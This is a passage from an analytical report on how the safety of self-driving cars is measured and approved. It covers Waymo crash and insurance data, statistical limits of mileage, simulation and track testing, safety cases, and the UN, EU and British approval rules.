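Insurance claims offer another check, because they do not depend on police reports and a liability claim involves an allegation of fault. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied claims over 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers, and no injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a follow-up over 25.3 million miles, in which property claims were 88% lower and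 injury claims 92% lower. Compared with drivers of recent car models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Claims are useful evidence about ordinary crashes, but 25 million miles is far too few to compare death rates.

### Disputes about the human benchmark

The human crash rates in these comparisons are open to question because many crashes go unreported. According to IIHS, this is true of about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this, using a national estimate of 32%, and accepts that the true share may differ between cities. Without the adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. For the advantage to disappear, the human rate would have to be more than five times too high.

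The size of the advantage is less certain. Waymo's injury crash rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Los Angeles (0.86), but its human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and only 2.49 in Los Angeles. The reported reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, mostly because the benchmarks differ. IIHS, which counted all police-reportable crashes, not only those with injuries, found a 35% reduction in San Francisco.

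Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody has good data on how many miles sober and attentive people drive. The comparison with recent car models corrects for old vehicles but not for bad drivers. Whether a driverless car should have to match an average driver or a careful one is not a statistical question, and whether being "safer on average" is a defence in court is a separate legal question.

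Empty cars also affect injury comparisons, because a robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal reports from all operators and found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle. In the crashes compared, 28% of those involving an ADS caused an injury, against 66% of those involving human drivers. The ADS figure rose to 44% when Jang counted only vehicles with people on board, so empty vehicles explained about 42% of the gap.

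Jang's finding is about how severe crashes are once they happen, so it does not challenge the evidence that Waymo has fewer crashes. On this point, Waymo replies convincingly that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which an airbag deploys are also 82% less common.

### Software updates and new cities

The rule of three assumes that the chance of a crash stays the same from mile to mile, but a software update can change it. Waymo's comparison pools the miles from every release since the service began. The company says that separating the miles by release would leave too few for each one to draw conclusions, and that researchers have long pooled data from different versions of other safety equipment, such as automatic braking.

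Waymo's defence of pooling miles across software releases holds up well for common injuries. The overall reduction in injury crashes was 82% both at the end of 2025 and in June 2026, although more than a third of all the miles were driven in the six months between. If recent releases had been much worse, the overall reduction would have shrunk.

The same defence does not work for deaths. At 4 million miles a week, a release used for two months covers about 35 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper bound would be 8.6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than eight times the national rate. Miles driven with earlier releases count as evidence only if the new release has not introduced a serious fault, and mileage cannot show that. For that, Waymo relies on internal checks before each release, including simulation.

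New cities raise a similar problem, because each has its own roads, weather and drivers. Waymo (2026) added Atlanta to its comparison in June. By the end of that month, its cars had driven 8.6 million miles there without a serious-injury crash, which its data lists as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, so a fleet no safer than they are would have had about a 15% chance of having none. The Atlanta figures for all injury crashes are more informative, because Waymo had about 7 when human drivers would have been expected to have 56.

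Small samples can also make self-driving vehicles look more dangerous than they are. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but Collision Repair Mag notes that this result was based on only about 555,000 miles.

None of Waymo's five areas has much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also point out that the cars drive on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Results from these places are weak evidence of how the cars would perform in a Minneapolis winter.

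### Failures that an average can hide

A self-driving car can have a good average safety record and still fail repeatedly in one kind of situation, because improvements elsewhere outweigh those failures. Waymo's figures show that the benefit varies widely by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404. In front-to-rear collisions the figures were 88 and 169, a much smaller improvement.

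Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, and most of the others also appeared to result from other people's mistakes. But the review found one recurring weakness, which was stopping in the wrong place.

In October 2025, for example, a routing error sent a Waymo car that was not ready for freeways onto US Route 101 in San Francisco. It stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles passed it safely. The next, an SUV, hit a pickup truck while trying to pass, and the pickup broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the pickup complained of back pain.

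The pickup never touched the Waymo car. Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which its car made no contact, because police data on human drivers do not count vehicles that made no contact. This exclusion is reasonable for a fair comparison, but it means a car can help cause a serious crash without affecting its company's crash rate.

These figures also omit the failures that led to Waymo's recalls over school buses and closed lanes, because the company linked no collisions to them. The closed lanes were on freeways, which the comparison excludes anyway. California's finding of an "imminent hazard" on freeways is therefore compatible with an 82% reduction in injury crashes on city streets.

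Rare events that affect a whole fleet are the hardest to judge from mileage. The Poisson calculations assume that crashes are independent, but in the San Francisco power cut hundreds of cars got stuck for the same reason on the same day. To judge how a fleet copes with power cuts, a regulator would have to count power cuts, and there are very few. If a fleet handled ten citywide power cuts without trouble, the 95% upper bound on its chance of failing in the next one would still be about 26%.

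## What can simulation, track tests and a safety case show?

Road miles provide little evidence about very rare events, so a developer needs other evidence before its cars carry passengers. An assessor, who may work for the developer, an outside firm or a regulator, usually starts with the list of scenarios the developer tested. The assessor then reviews simulated trips, track tests and comparisons with a model of a careful human driver. The safety case combines the results into one argument.

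### Scenario catalogues

A scenario describes a road, the conditions on it, the other road users and what they do over time. In a cut-in, for example, another vehicle moves into the lane just ahead. An engineer can treat the gap between the vehicles and the difference in their speeds as variables, so that each pair of values gives a separate test. The German PEGASUS project built its method on such variables because testing by distance alone was impractical, according to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026).

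Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware, an open-source automated driving system. They extracted 11,701 real cut-ins from a public dataset, graded the possible situations by how hard the car would have to brake, and chose 36 test cases. Autoware passed all 36 in simulation. But it passed the tests for only 6 of the 14 driving skills in the catalogue, and it had a collision in 79% of the tests in which someone crossed the road away from a crosswalk.

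Nobody can test every gap and speed, so *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a car that passes one test will very probably pass similar ones, and places the tests closer together where the situation is harder. The assumption is reasonable for braking, which changes smoothly with speed and distance, but less so for software faults. In a later test, Autoware got stuck in a roundabout only when another vehicle was in one particular position relative to it, which a sample of positions could easily miss.

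Engineers call a catalogue's completeness its "coverage". *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures of it: the share of the ODD that the recorded scenarios cover, and the share of recorded driving that fits the catalogue's categories. A high score on the second may only mean that nothing unusual happened during recording.

*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) adds that expert-written labels cannot reveal a scenario that no label describes. It mentions a statistical approach in which researchers suppose a category is missing, assume a frequency for it, and calculate how many scenarios they would need to collect to find it. If the category makes up one in 10,000 scenarios, they would need about 30,000 scenarios for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, according to the rule of three. This number depends on the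 assumed frequency, which researchers have to guess because they have never observed the category.

A perfect test score can still leave an obvious situation untested. Autoware made the right decision at a traffic light in all 40 test cases, but those cases only checked its response to a working light, so they don't show how it would respond to a dark one.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

The main international standard for such gaps is ISO 21448, published in 2022. It covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) attributes this inadequacy to incomplete requirements and the technical limits of the system. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a sensor that stops working.

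ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas. A scenario counts as hazardous if it makes the vehicle behave in a way that could cause harm.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Engineers have described it, and the car handles it | Engineers have described it, and the car behaves dangerously |
| **Unknown** | Nobody has described it, but the car would handle it | Nobody has described it, and the car would behave dangerously |

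Testing is meant to shrink the unknown hazardous area in two steps. First, engineers make a hazardous scenario known by finding it through exploratory driving or simulation. Then they change the software or narrow the ODD so that the scenario is no longer hazardous. The roundabout fault went through both steps when Liu's team reported it and Autoware's developers fixed it.

Progress is hard to measure. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) says that the size of each area represents the number of scenarios, not their risk. A developer could resolve hundreds of very rare scenarios and leave a common one that does more harm than all of them combined. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) says that the standard has no method for measuring how many hazardous scenarios exist or how often they occur. It suggests 16 ways to evaluate the residual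 risk instead.

In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) work through one of the standard's examples of how a manufacturer can set a numerical target, using automatic emergency braking. The hazard is a car that brakes for no reason and gets hit from behind. The manufacturer may accept this risk if needless braking is no more common than rear-end collisions caused by humans. Suppose drivers in a country cover 500 billion km a year and have 250,000 rear-end collisions, or one every 2 million km. By the rule of three, the test cars would have to drive 6 million km without braking needlessly.

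A manufacturer has to repeat this calculation for every kind of hazardous behaviour, and for an ADS the distances become impractical. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the methods proposed for reducing the distance. They found gaps or other serious weaknesses in every method, and none could fully replace road testing. They also quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a newer ISO document on automated driving, which suggests that about as much test driving as for today's Level 2 systems "seems appropriate" for Level 3. That amount is a judgement about what is practical, and it is far less than the statistical calculation would require.

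### Importance sampling

Simulated miles are cheap, but most of them are uneventful. Importance sampling makes rare hazards common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. The formula is:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ [p(x) / q(x)] × F(x)

Here n is the number of simulated trips, and the sum runs over all of them. For each trip x, p(x) is its probability in real traffic, q(x) is its probability in the simulation, and F(x) is 1 if the car fails and 0 otherwise. The weight p(x)/q(x) reduces the influence of trips that are more common in the simulation than in real traffic.

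Suppose a hazard occurs on one real trip in a million (10^-6), and engineers put it into 10% of 10,000 simulated trips. Each of these 1,000 trips has a weight of 10^-6 / 0.1 = 10^-5. If the car fails on 50 of them, the estimated rate is 50 × 10^-5 / 10,000 = 5 × 10^-8 failures per trip. A simulation with natural traffic would need about a billion trips to produce 50 such failures.

Chance could easily have produced 40 or 60 failures instead of 50, so the 95% interval runs from about 3.7 × 10^-8 to 6.6 × 10^-8. But this interval is calculated as if the hazard's frequency were known exactly. If the hazard is five times as common as estimated, the failure rate is also five times as high, at 2.5 × 10^-7. A fleet that makes 500,000 trips a week would then have a failure about every 8 weeks instead of every 40. Simulating more trips would narrow the interval but wouldn't correct an error in the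 hazard's estimated frequency.

The frequencies therefore matter a great deal. Liu and colleagues modelled ordinary traffic on recordings of human drivers. These recordings contain too few crashes, so they made simulated drivers sometimes overlook a nearby vehicle, and adjusted how often this happened until the mix of crashes resembled real statistics. The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the real rate of 3.00 in Michigan. Autoware, which is not a commercial robotaxi system, crashed about 1,000 times as often.

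This calibration works for hazards that make humans crash. It is much less useful for situations that people handle easily and software does not, because those rarely appear in crash statistics. Human drivers pass thousands of closed ramps without incident, so police reports are a poor basis for estimating how often a robotaxi will meet one. A hazard missing from the simulator adds nothing to the estimate, however common it is on the road.

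### Does the simulator match the road?

Importance sampling also assumes that the car fails in simulation when it would fail on the road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of how simulation differs from reality. Testing in a simulator creates false confidence if driving there is easier than on the road, and the simulator's own errors can cause false alarms. Most of the studies compared sensor data or driving behaviour, and only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions.

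A smaller experiment produced both kinds of error. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove a small-scale car around indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the runs in simulation. They tested a modular system, with separate parts for perception, planning and control, and an end-to-end system, in which one neural network turns camera images into driving commands. In a third set of runs, they added virtual obstacles to the real car's sensor data.

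| Test | Failures on the real track | Failures in simulation | Failures with virtual obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular system, difficult obstacles | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end system, difficult obstacles | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end system, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

When the researchers gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles, it passed all eight runs on the track and all eight in simulation. Its failures had therefore come from perception, which the simulator had made too easy. These runs show that simulation can be wrong in both directions, and that adding virtual hazards to real sensor data is a promising compromise. But there were only a handful of them, with a toy-sized car, so we cannot estimate from them how often a robotaxi simulator is wrong.

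Liu and colleagues also gave Autoware the true positions of other road users, so their crash rate excludes crashes caused by perception errors. They say the main obstacles to better results are the limited realism of simulated sensors and of simulated people.

Newer simulators learn to generate traffic scenes from recorded driving, which contains very few crashes. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes a test of whether these simulators can show a collision at all. Reviewers watch generated videos of 100 scenes and, when no collision occurs, record what happens instead, such as a road user vanishing. A car tested in such a simulator could therefore pass because a pedestrian vanished, not because the car avoided them.

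Simulation can also overstate danger. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) notes that simulated crashes often leave out the other driver's emergency response, such as late braking. This makes simulated traffic more aggressive than real traffic, and developers may spend time on crashes that would not happen.

### Track tests

Track tests use real brakes, tyres and sensors in real light. They can show that the whole vehicle does what the simulator predicted, at least in situations the testers can stage. Liu's team used low robotic platforms carrying a dummy car and a dummy child, which a test car can hit without endangering anyone. A Tesla with Full Self-Driving, a driver assistance system, passed all ten of its test cases.

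The team presents this as a demonstration of the method, and ten passes are far too few to show that failures are rare. Testers can switch off a traffic signal on a track, but they can't stage a power cut that affects hundreds of cars at once.

### Comparing the car with a careful human

Some crashes are unavoidable, so an assessor needs a way to decide which ones count against the automated driving system (ADS). The assessor can compare the ADS with a reference driver model, which simulates a human driver in the same situation. If the model avoids the crash, the ADS should have avoided it too.

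UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on highways, contains two models of a "competent and careful" driver. In the first, the driver notices a cut-in once the other vehicle has moved 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, reacts after 1.15 seconds, and brakes hard if a collision is less than two seconds away. In the second, the driver judges how great the risk is and can brake gently early.

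*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) tested both models on 38 real cut-ins in which a human driver had narrowly avoided a crash. The first model crashed in 3 of them. In the other 35, it braked later than the human in 24, earlier in 7, and not at all in 4. The second model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 cases. The researchers concluded that the first model is not competent enough and the second is too careful.

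This comparison is slightly biased against the first model, because near-crashes include only drivers who avoided a crash. Other attentive drivers might have crashed in the same situations. Even so, an ADS could match the first model and still hit a car that a real person avoided.

Waymo compares its system with its own model of a driver who is sober and always watching the road. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a 2022 company study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, reports simulations of 16 dangerous situations based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's system avoided 12 collisions and the model avoided 10. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that the company can make the test stricter by giving the model a faster reaction time. The standard of care therefore depends partly on a setting that the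 developer chooses.

The model also starts at whatever speed the Waymo car was already driving. This matters in the case of the child hit in Santa Monica. According to Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph, more than twice the speed at which the Waymo car did. The crash happened in a school zone at about 8:30 in the morning, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by federal investigators. A careful driver might already have been going slower than 17 mph, the Waymo car's speed before it braked, and the model cannot test that possibility.

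None of these models helps much with closed ramps or dark signals. They represent the last seconds before a collision, and the two UN models can respond only by braking. To judge a car in a work zone, an assessor would need a model of how people figure out where they are supposed to drive.

### The safety case

A safety case has three parts: a claim about the system, evidence for the claim, and an argument for why the evidence is enough. Large claims rest on smaller ones, so the document is structured like a tree. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) notes that international rules already require such an argument for type approval.

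The best-known standard is UL 4600, a voluntary US standard for autonomous products. It lists claims that a safety case should address, and the manufacturer supplies the arguments and evidence. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), a draft of the standard requires the manufacturer to support the claim that perception works acceptably by reporting at least how often the system misses real objects and how often it detects objects that are not there. But UL 4600 sets no pass mark, as *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024) points out.

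The ISO documents fill in different branches of the tree.

| Document | Part of the safety case it helps with |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems |
| ISO 21448 | Situations the working system cannot handle |
| ISO 34502 | Scenario-based testing |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Artificial intelligence in road vehicles |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Design and testing of automated driving systems |

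Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) found in *Toward a Harmonized Approach* that the field still lacks explicit requirements for how to build a safety case's argument. They propose separate arguments about the product, the process that produced it, compliance with laws and standards, the context, and the soundness of the reasoning.

### A safety case for dark traffic signals

Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its cars create no unreasonable risk when traffic signals lose power. It could support this with four smaller claims.

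| Claim | Evidence | Where judgement comes in |
|---|---|---|
| The system recognises a dark signal | Camera recordings, simulation, and maps showing where signals should be | How many misses are acceptable |
| The car treats the junction as a four-way stop and crosses safely | Simulated trips and track tests | How often other drivers will fail to stop |
| A car that asks for help gets it quickly | Response times of remote staff | How many cars will ask at once |
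| The company can withdraw its cars if staff cannot keep up | Drills and tests of the ODD controls | When to withdraw them |

The first claim is that the car recognises a dark signal. Even at a miss rate of one in 1,000, Waymo's cars would have failed to recognise about seven of the more than 7,000 dark signals they crossed on the day of the San Francisco power cut. By the rule of three, the company would need about 3,000 tests without a miss to show that its rate is below one in 1,000. It could run that many only in simulation or on recordings, so the claim depends on how well those represent a real dark signal at night or in rain.

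The third claim depends on a forecast of how often cars will request help. If 600 cars each reach a dark signal every three minutes, they make 200 crossings a minute. If 5% of crossings lead to a request and each request takes two minutes, 20 staff are busy all the time. If 20% lead to a request, the company needs 80 staff. Tests with one car cannot show which percentage is right, because cars may request help more often when the traffic around them is disorderly.

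Someone must also judge whether these four claims are enough. For example, they don't cover a signal with only one dead lamp or a police officer who arrives to direct traffic.

End-to-end systems make the first claim harder to support, because they may have no separate signal-recognition component for an assessor to test. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) says that the public evidence for such systems is mostly benchmark scores, and that practical systems will probably need separate software to monitor or limit the neural network. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extends hazard analysis to how developers collect data and train the network. An assessor could then ask how many dark signals were in the training data, although a large number would not prove that the car had learned what to do.

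### Criticisms and replies

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is, a confirmation bias that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson raised as a problem in 2011. One example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. A British inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the fire hazard, partly because the people preparing it assumed that a plane with 30 years of service was safe.

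Another problem is that nobody knows how to measure confidence in the whole argument. If a case needs five independent claims and we are 95% sure of each, we should be only about 77% sure that all five are true. But the claims are rarely independent, since one flaw in a simulator could undermine several at once. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate overall confidence. In a 2017 investigation cited in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026), Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway showed that these methods can give implausible results. They recommended more validation before anyone relies on the methods to approve a critical system.

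An assessor whom the developer chooses and pays may lose the next contract by being strict, and without a pass mark the assessor can easily accept a doubtful claim.

Independent review is the usual safeguard, but a formally independent reviewer can still fail to check the work. Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod's independent adviser had approved the work without reading the reports. Outside testing is a stronger check, because the tester produces new evidence. Liu's method needs no knowledge of the software, and the team attached only a GPS unit to the Tesla. A regulator or a group of insurers could pay for such tests, which would also deal with the conflict of interest.

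Writers of safety cases can also use a method called Assurance 2.0, in which they record reasons why a claim might be false and answer each one. This helps counter confirmation bias, but only for objections that somebody thinks of. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) says that the method still lacks a standard way to check that a safety case covers everything relevant, and that it is poorly suited to frequent software updates.

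UL 4600 also requires the company to keep checking the safety case after deployment. The company must track safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the case's claims still hold, and act when one crosses its limit. In the dark-signal example, an indicator could be the share of requests that remote staff answer within 30 seconds. If it fell below 99%, the company would have to revise the safety case, hire more staff or keep some cars off the road. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) notes that companies have many examples of indicators but often little explanation of how each one improves safety. It proposes further indicators to check whether the first ones work.

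Indicators are most useful for problems that build up gradually. Remote staff might answer every request in ten seconds on an ordinary day, but the company still wouldn't know how they would cope with a citywide power cut. It could learn more from a drill in which hundreds of simulated cars send the real staff requests for help at the same time.

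## What does approval before deployment check under the UN, European, British and Asian rules?

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules voted for two sets of rules on automated driving systems (ADSs). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 contains the same technical requirements in a form that also suits self-certification. Both require the manufacturer to argue in a safety case that its system is safe enough, and then to monitor it on the road. The EU, Britain, Germany, Japan and China also have their own rules, which differ mainly in who examines the roads where the vehicle will drive and what an authority can do after an unforeseen failure.

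### Two instruments with different legal force

Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose parties include the EU, Japan, South Korea and the UK. They recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer needs only one approval for all the countries that apply the regulation. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the regulation to take effect about a month after the vote, but the UN treaty notice gives the parties until the end of January 2027 to object.

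The Global Technical Regulation falls under a 1998 treaty whose parties also include the US and China. Twelve parties, including the US, China, the EU, Japan and the UK, approved the regulation by consensus, and three abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). It does not bind manufacturers directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party should start a process to put some or all of the text into its own law, and must give its reasons in writing if it decides it cannot.

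Both texts rely less on pass/fail tests than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring, as Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, told the forum in March 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced*, 2026). A manufacturer therefore cannot simply tune its system to pass a fixed list of tests. But an authority has to judge an argument, and two competent authorities may judge the same argument differently. Since countries recognise one another's approvals, a manufacturer with a weak safety case could take it to the most lenient authority.

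### What the manufacturer must show

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists five duties from the January 2026 draft, and UN News describes the same five in the version the forum adopted.

1. **Safety management system.** The manufacturer shows that it has processes for finding and correcting hazards during development, production and use. The authority audits these processes.
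2. **Credible test environments.** The manufacturer shows that its simulator, track tests and road tests are realistic enough to support the conclusions it draws from them.
3. **Safety case.** The manufacturer submits claims, arguments and evidence that the ADS meets the requirements and poses no unreasonable risk.
4. **In-service monitoring.** The manufacturer watches its vehicles after deployment and reports critical and significant occurrences to the authority.
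5. **Data recording.** Each vehicle stores safety-relevant data about how the ADS performed.

According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the final changes to the Global Technical Regulation require image recording from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. That should be enough to reconstruct most collisions, but it may not explain how a car came to be in a closed lane. At 65 mph a car covers about 200 metres in seven seconds, so the images would not show a closure sign that the car missed a mile before the collision.

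Approval under Regulation No. 185 covers a vehicle together with its ADS, which is awkward for a developer that supplies the same system to several vehicle makers. In October 2026, the UK and its approval agency discussed approving the ADS as a separate unit. GlobalAutoRegs reports that they expected this to avoid repeated assessments, but also listed "unclear legal responsibility" among the difficulties.

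### What the authority checks

The authority audits the company, reviews the safety case and can run confirmatory tests to check whether the vehicle behaves as claimed in the safety case. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), regulators also audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions.

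A guidance document will explain how to apply these checks. Proposals for its wording, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), fill in some of the detail:

- The assessor chooses confirmatory tests by looking at the ADS feature, its operational design domain (ODD) and the scenarios in the safety case. The tests may be virtual, and may take place inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it.
- The assessor can judge how complete the scenarios are from the operating environment, the driving skills, the types of scenario and the traffic rules they cover. No single one of these is sufficient.
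- If the ADS is involved in a collision during the manufacturer's road tests or the confirmatory tests, the manufacturer must find the root cause. If the ADS contributed, the manufacturer must show before approval that it has dealt with the cause.

The assessor starts from the manufacturer's own documents, so a situation missing from the safety case may also be missing from the confirmatory tests. Tests at and beyond the ODD boundary are the best protection against this, because they let the assessor look where the manufacturer had less reason to. For example, an assessor could switch off the signals at a test junction even if the safety case covers only working signals.

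The guidance will add no new obligations and is not yet final. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the forum may adopt it in March 2027, so Regulation No. 185 could be in force for several weeks before the guidance explaining it is adopted.

In a September 2026 paper, the UK pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment, and some assessments have no matching requirement. When a requirement has no assessment, the authority has to work out for itself how to check it.

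### "Competent and careful" and "unreasonable risk"

According to Connected Automated Driving, the central requirement is that an ADS must be "free from unreasonable safety risk" and drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". Such a driver is a stricter benchmark than the average driver in most crash statistics.

Two earlier sets of rules, UN Regulation No. 157 and the EU's 2022 regulation, use the same comparison, defining an unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk that is "increased compared to a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), who quote this definition in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, point out that neither regulation defines "risk" or "safety".

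How an authority reads the word "overall" determines whether poor performance in edge cases can block approval. If it adds up the risk across all situations, a system that is much better than people at intersections but worse than them in work zones can pass. If it compares the system with people in each kind of situation, the same system fails. The definition favours the first reading, but the second is probably closer to what the public expects of a careful driver, whose skill at intersections does not excuse poor driving in work zones.

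The manufacturer also has a say in how the human driver standard is determined. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats this standard as a "general concept" and would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply it. They may use a simulated reference driver, rules about behaviour, or both, and no option is presumed better. Tests of the two driver models in Regulation No. 157 showed that the choice of model can decide whether a crash counts as avoidable.

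### Foreseeable events, unforeseen events and the edge of the ODD

Autocrypt's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle security company, describes the safety objective as preventing deaths and injuries within the ODD that are both reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A collision is therefore not in itself a breach if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it or no careful driver could have avoided it. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that Regulation No. 157 uses its driver models to separate preventable scenarios from the rest. No comparable model exists for foreseeability, so the manufacturer, and then the authority, must judge what is foreseeable.

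The texts name many unusual situations. An annex describes the behaviour of animals in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. In May 2026, the campaign group Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user", and some experts asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects. They postponed the question to a later meeting.

Under the proposed guidance, an ADS must also have a strategy for detecting and responding to instructions from police officers and others who direct traffic, such as to pull over, move out of the way or avoid a road. The manufacturer may rely on remote staff or let the officer drive the car, so the strategy does not have to be automatic. A separate requirement forbids unreasonable disruption of traffic.

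When an ADS cannot continue, it must fall back to a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's name for a stable stop. According to Autocrypt, some features need a person who can take over, and stop the vehicle if that person does not respond. Others must handle the fallback without anyone. This fallback is the main protection against events that nobody listed, but it works only if the system detects that something is wrong. A system that confidently misreads a situation will not stop. The Waymo cars that drove between cones in May 2026 kept going.

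Stopping can cause harm. In September 2026 the UK listed open questions about the mitigated risk condition, including what an ADS must do once it has stopped and what it must record. The drafting group listed remote assistance among the subjects that the original texts did not address. A UK paper of October 2026 raised the possibility of new requirements for when an ADS does not receive the expected remote support, as happened in the San Francisco power cut. A manufacturer may cover this problem in its safety case, but the rules give the authority little basis for judging its solution.

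Japan has raised a related problem with end-to-end systems. It is hard to reproduce their mistakes or trace the root cause, which the proposed guidance calls for after a test collision. In October, Japan suggested that the group first identify the issues, then discuss whether these systems need their own requirements, and only then draft amendments.

### The European Union

Regulation 2022/1426 has provided EU type approval for fully automated vehicles since 2022. It is more traditional than the UN rules because it contains performance requirements and tests. According to the text on EUR-Lex, these are not enough for such complex systems, so the manufacturer must also provide documents demonstrating that the ADS is free of unreasonable safety risks.

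The regulation also suggests a possible target for manufacturers of one death per ten million hours of operation. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to show this by driving alone. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would take about five and a half years. The target can guide the safety case, but no manufacturer could prove on the road before approval that it had met it.

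The 2022 rules also limit each type of vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year in the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted this limit in March, but only for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h.

For valet parking, the amendment is stricter than the general standard. The car must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in or crossing its path, which is realistic at parking speeds. The approval authority sets the pass/fail criteria and can add scenarios within the ODD. Testers place an object behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp, for example, and check whether the car stops.

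The manufacturer specifies the size of the "smallest relevant object", which the amendment defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Unless the authority questions the manufacturer's choice, a car could therefore pass every test with an object the size of a standing child and still miss a seated toddler. The operating manual must also include "strategies in case of unexpected incidents", but the requirement does not specify which incidents.

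EU approval lets a manufacturer put a vehicle type on the market. Member states can still regulate where and how automated vehicles operate on their roads, so a robotaxi company may also need local permission. If a vehicle presents a serious risk after approval, national authorities can require the manufacturer to correct it, restrict its use or order a recall. They can act without first proving that the vehicle breaks a technical rule, which is useful when the rules do not cover the failure.

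### Britain

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a separate British authorisation on top of ordinary vehicle approval. The government authorises a vehicle if it can drive itself "safely and legally". The Act defines "safely" as driving to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" as driving with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law.

The Act requires the government to write a statement of safety principles setting out what is acceptable. The government must write it with the aim that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that roads in Great Britain will be safer with these vehicles than without them. Parliament thus chose a careful driver as the benchmark rather than an average one, but did not specify how to measure that driver's safety, or whether the comparison applies to each kind of situation or to driving as a whole.

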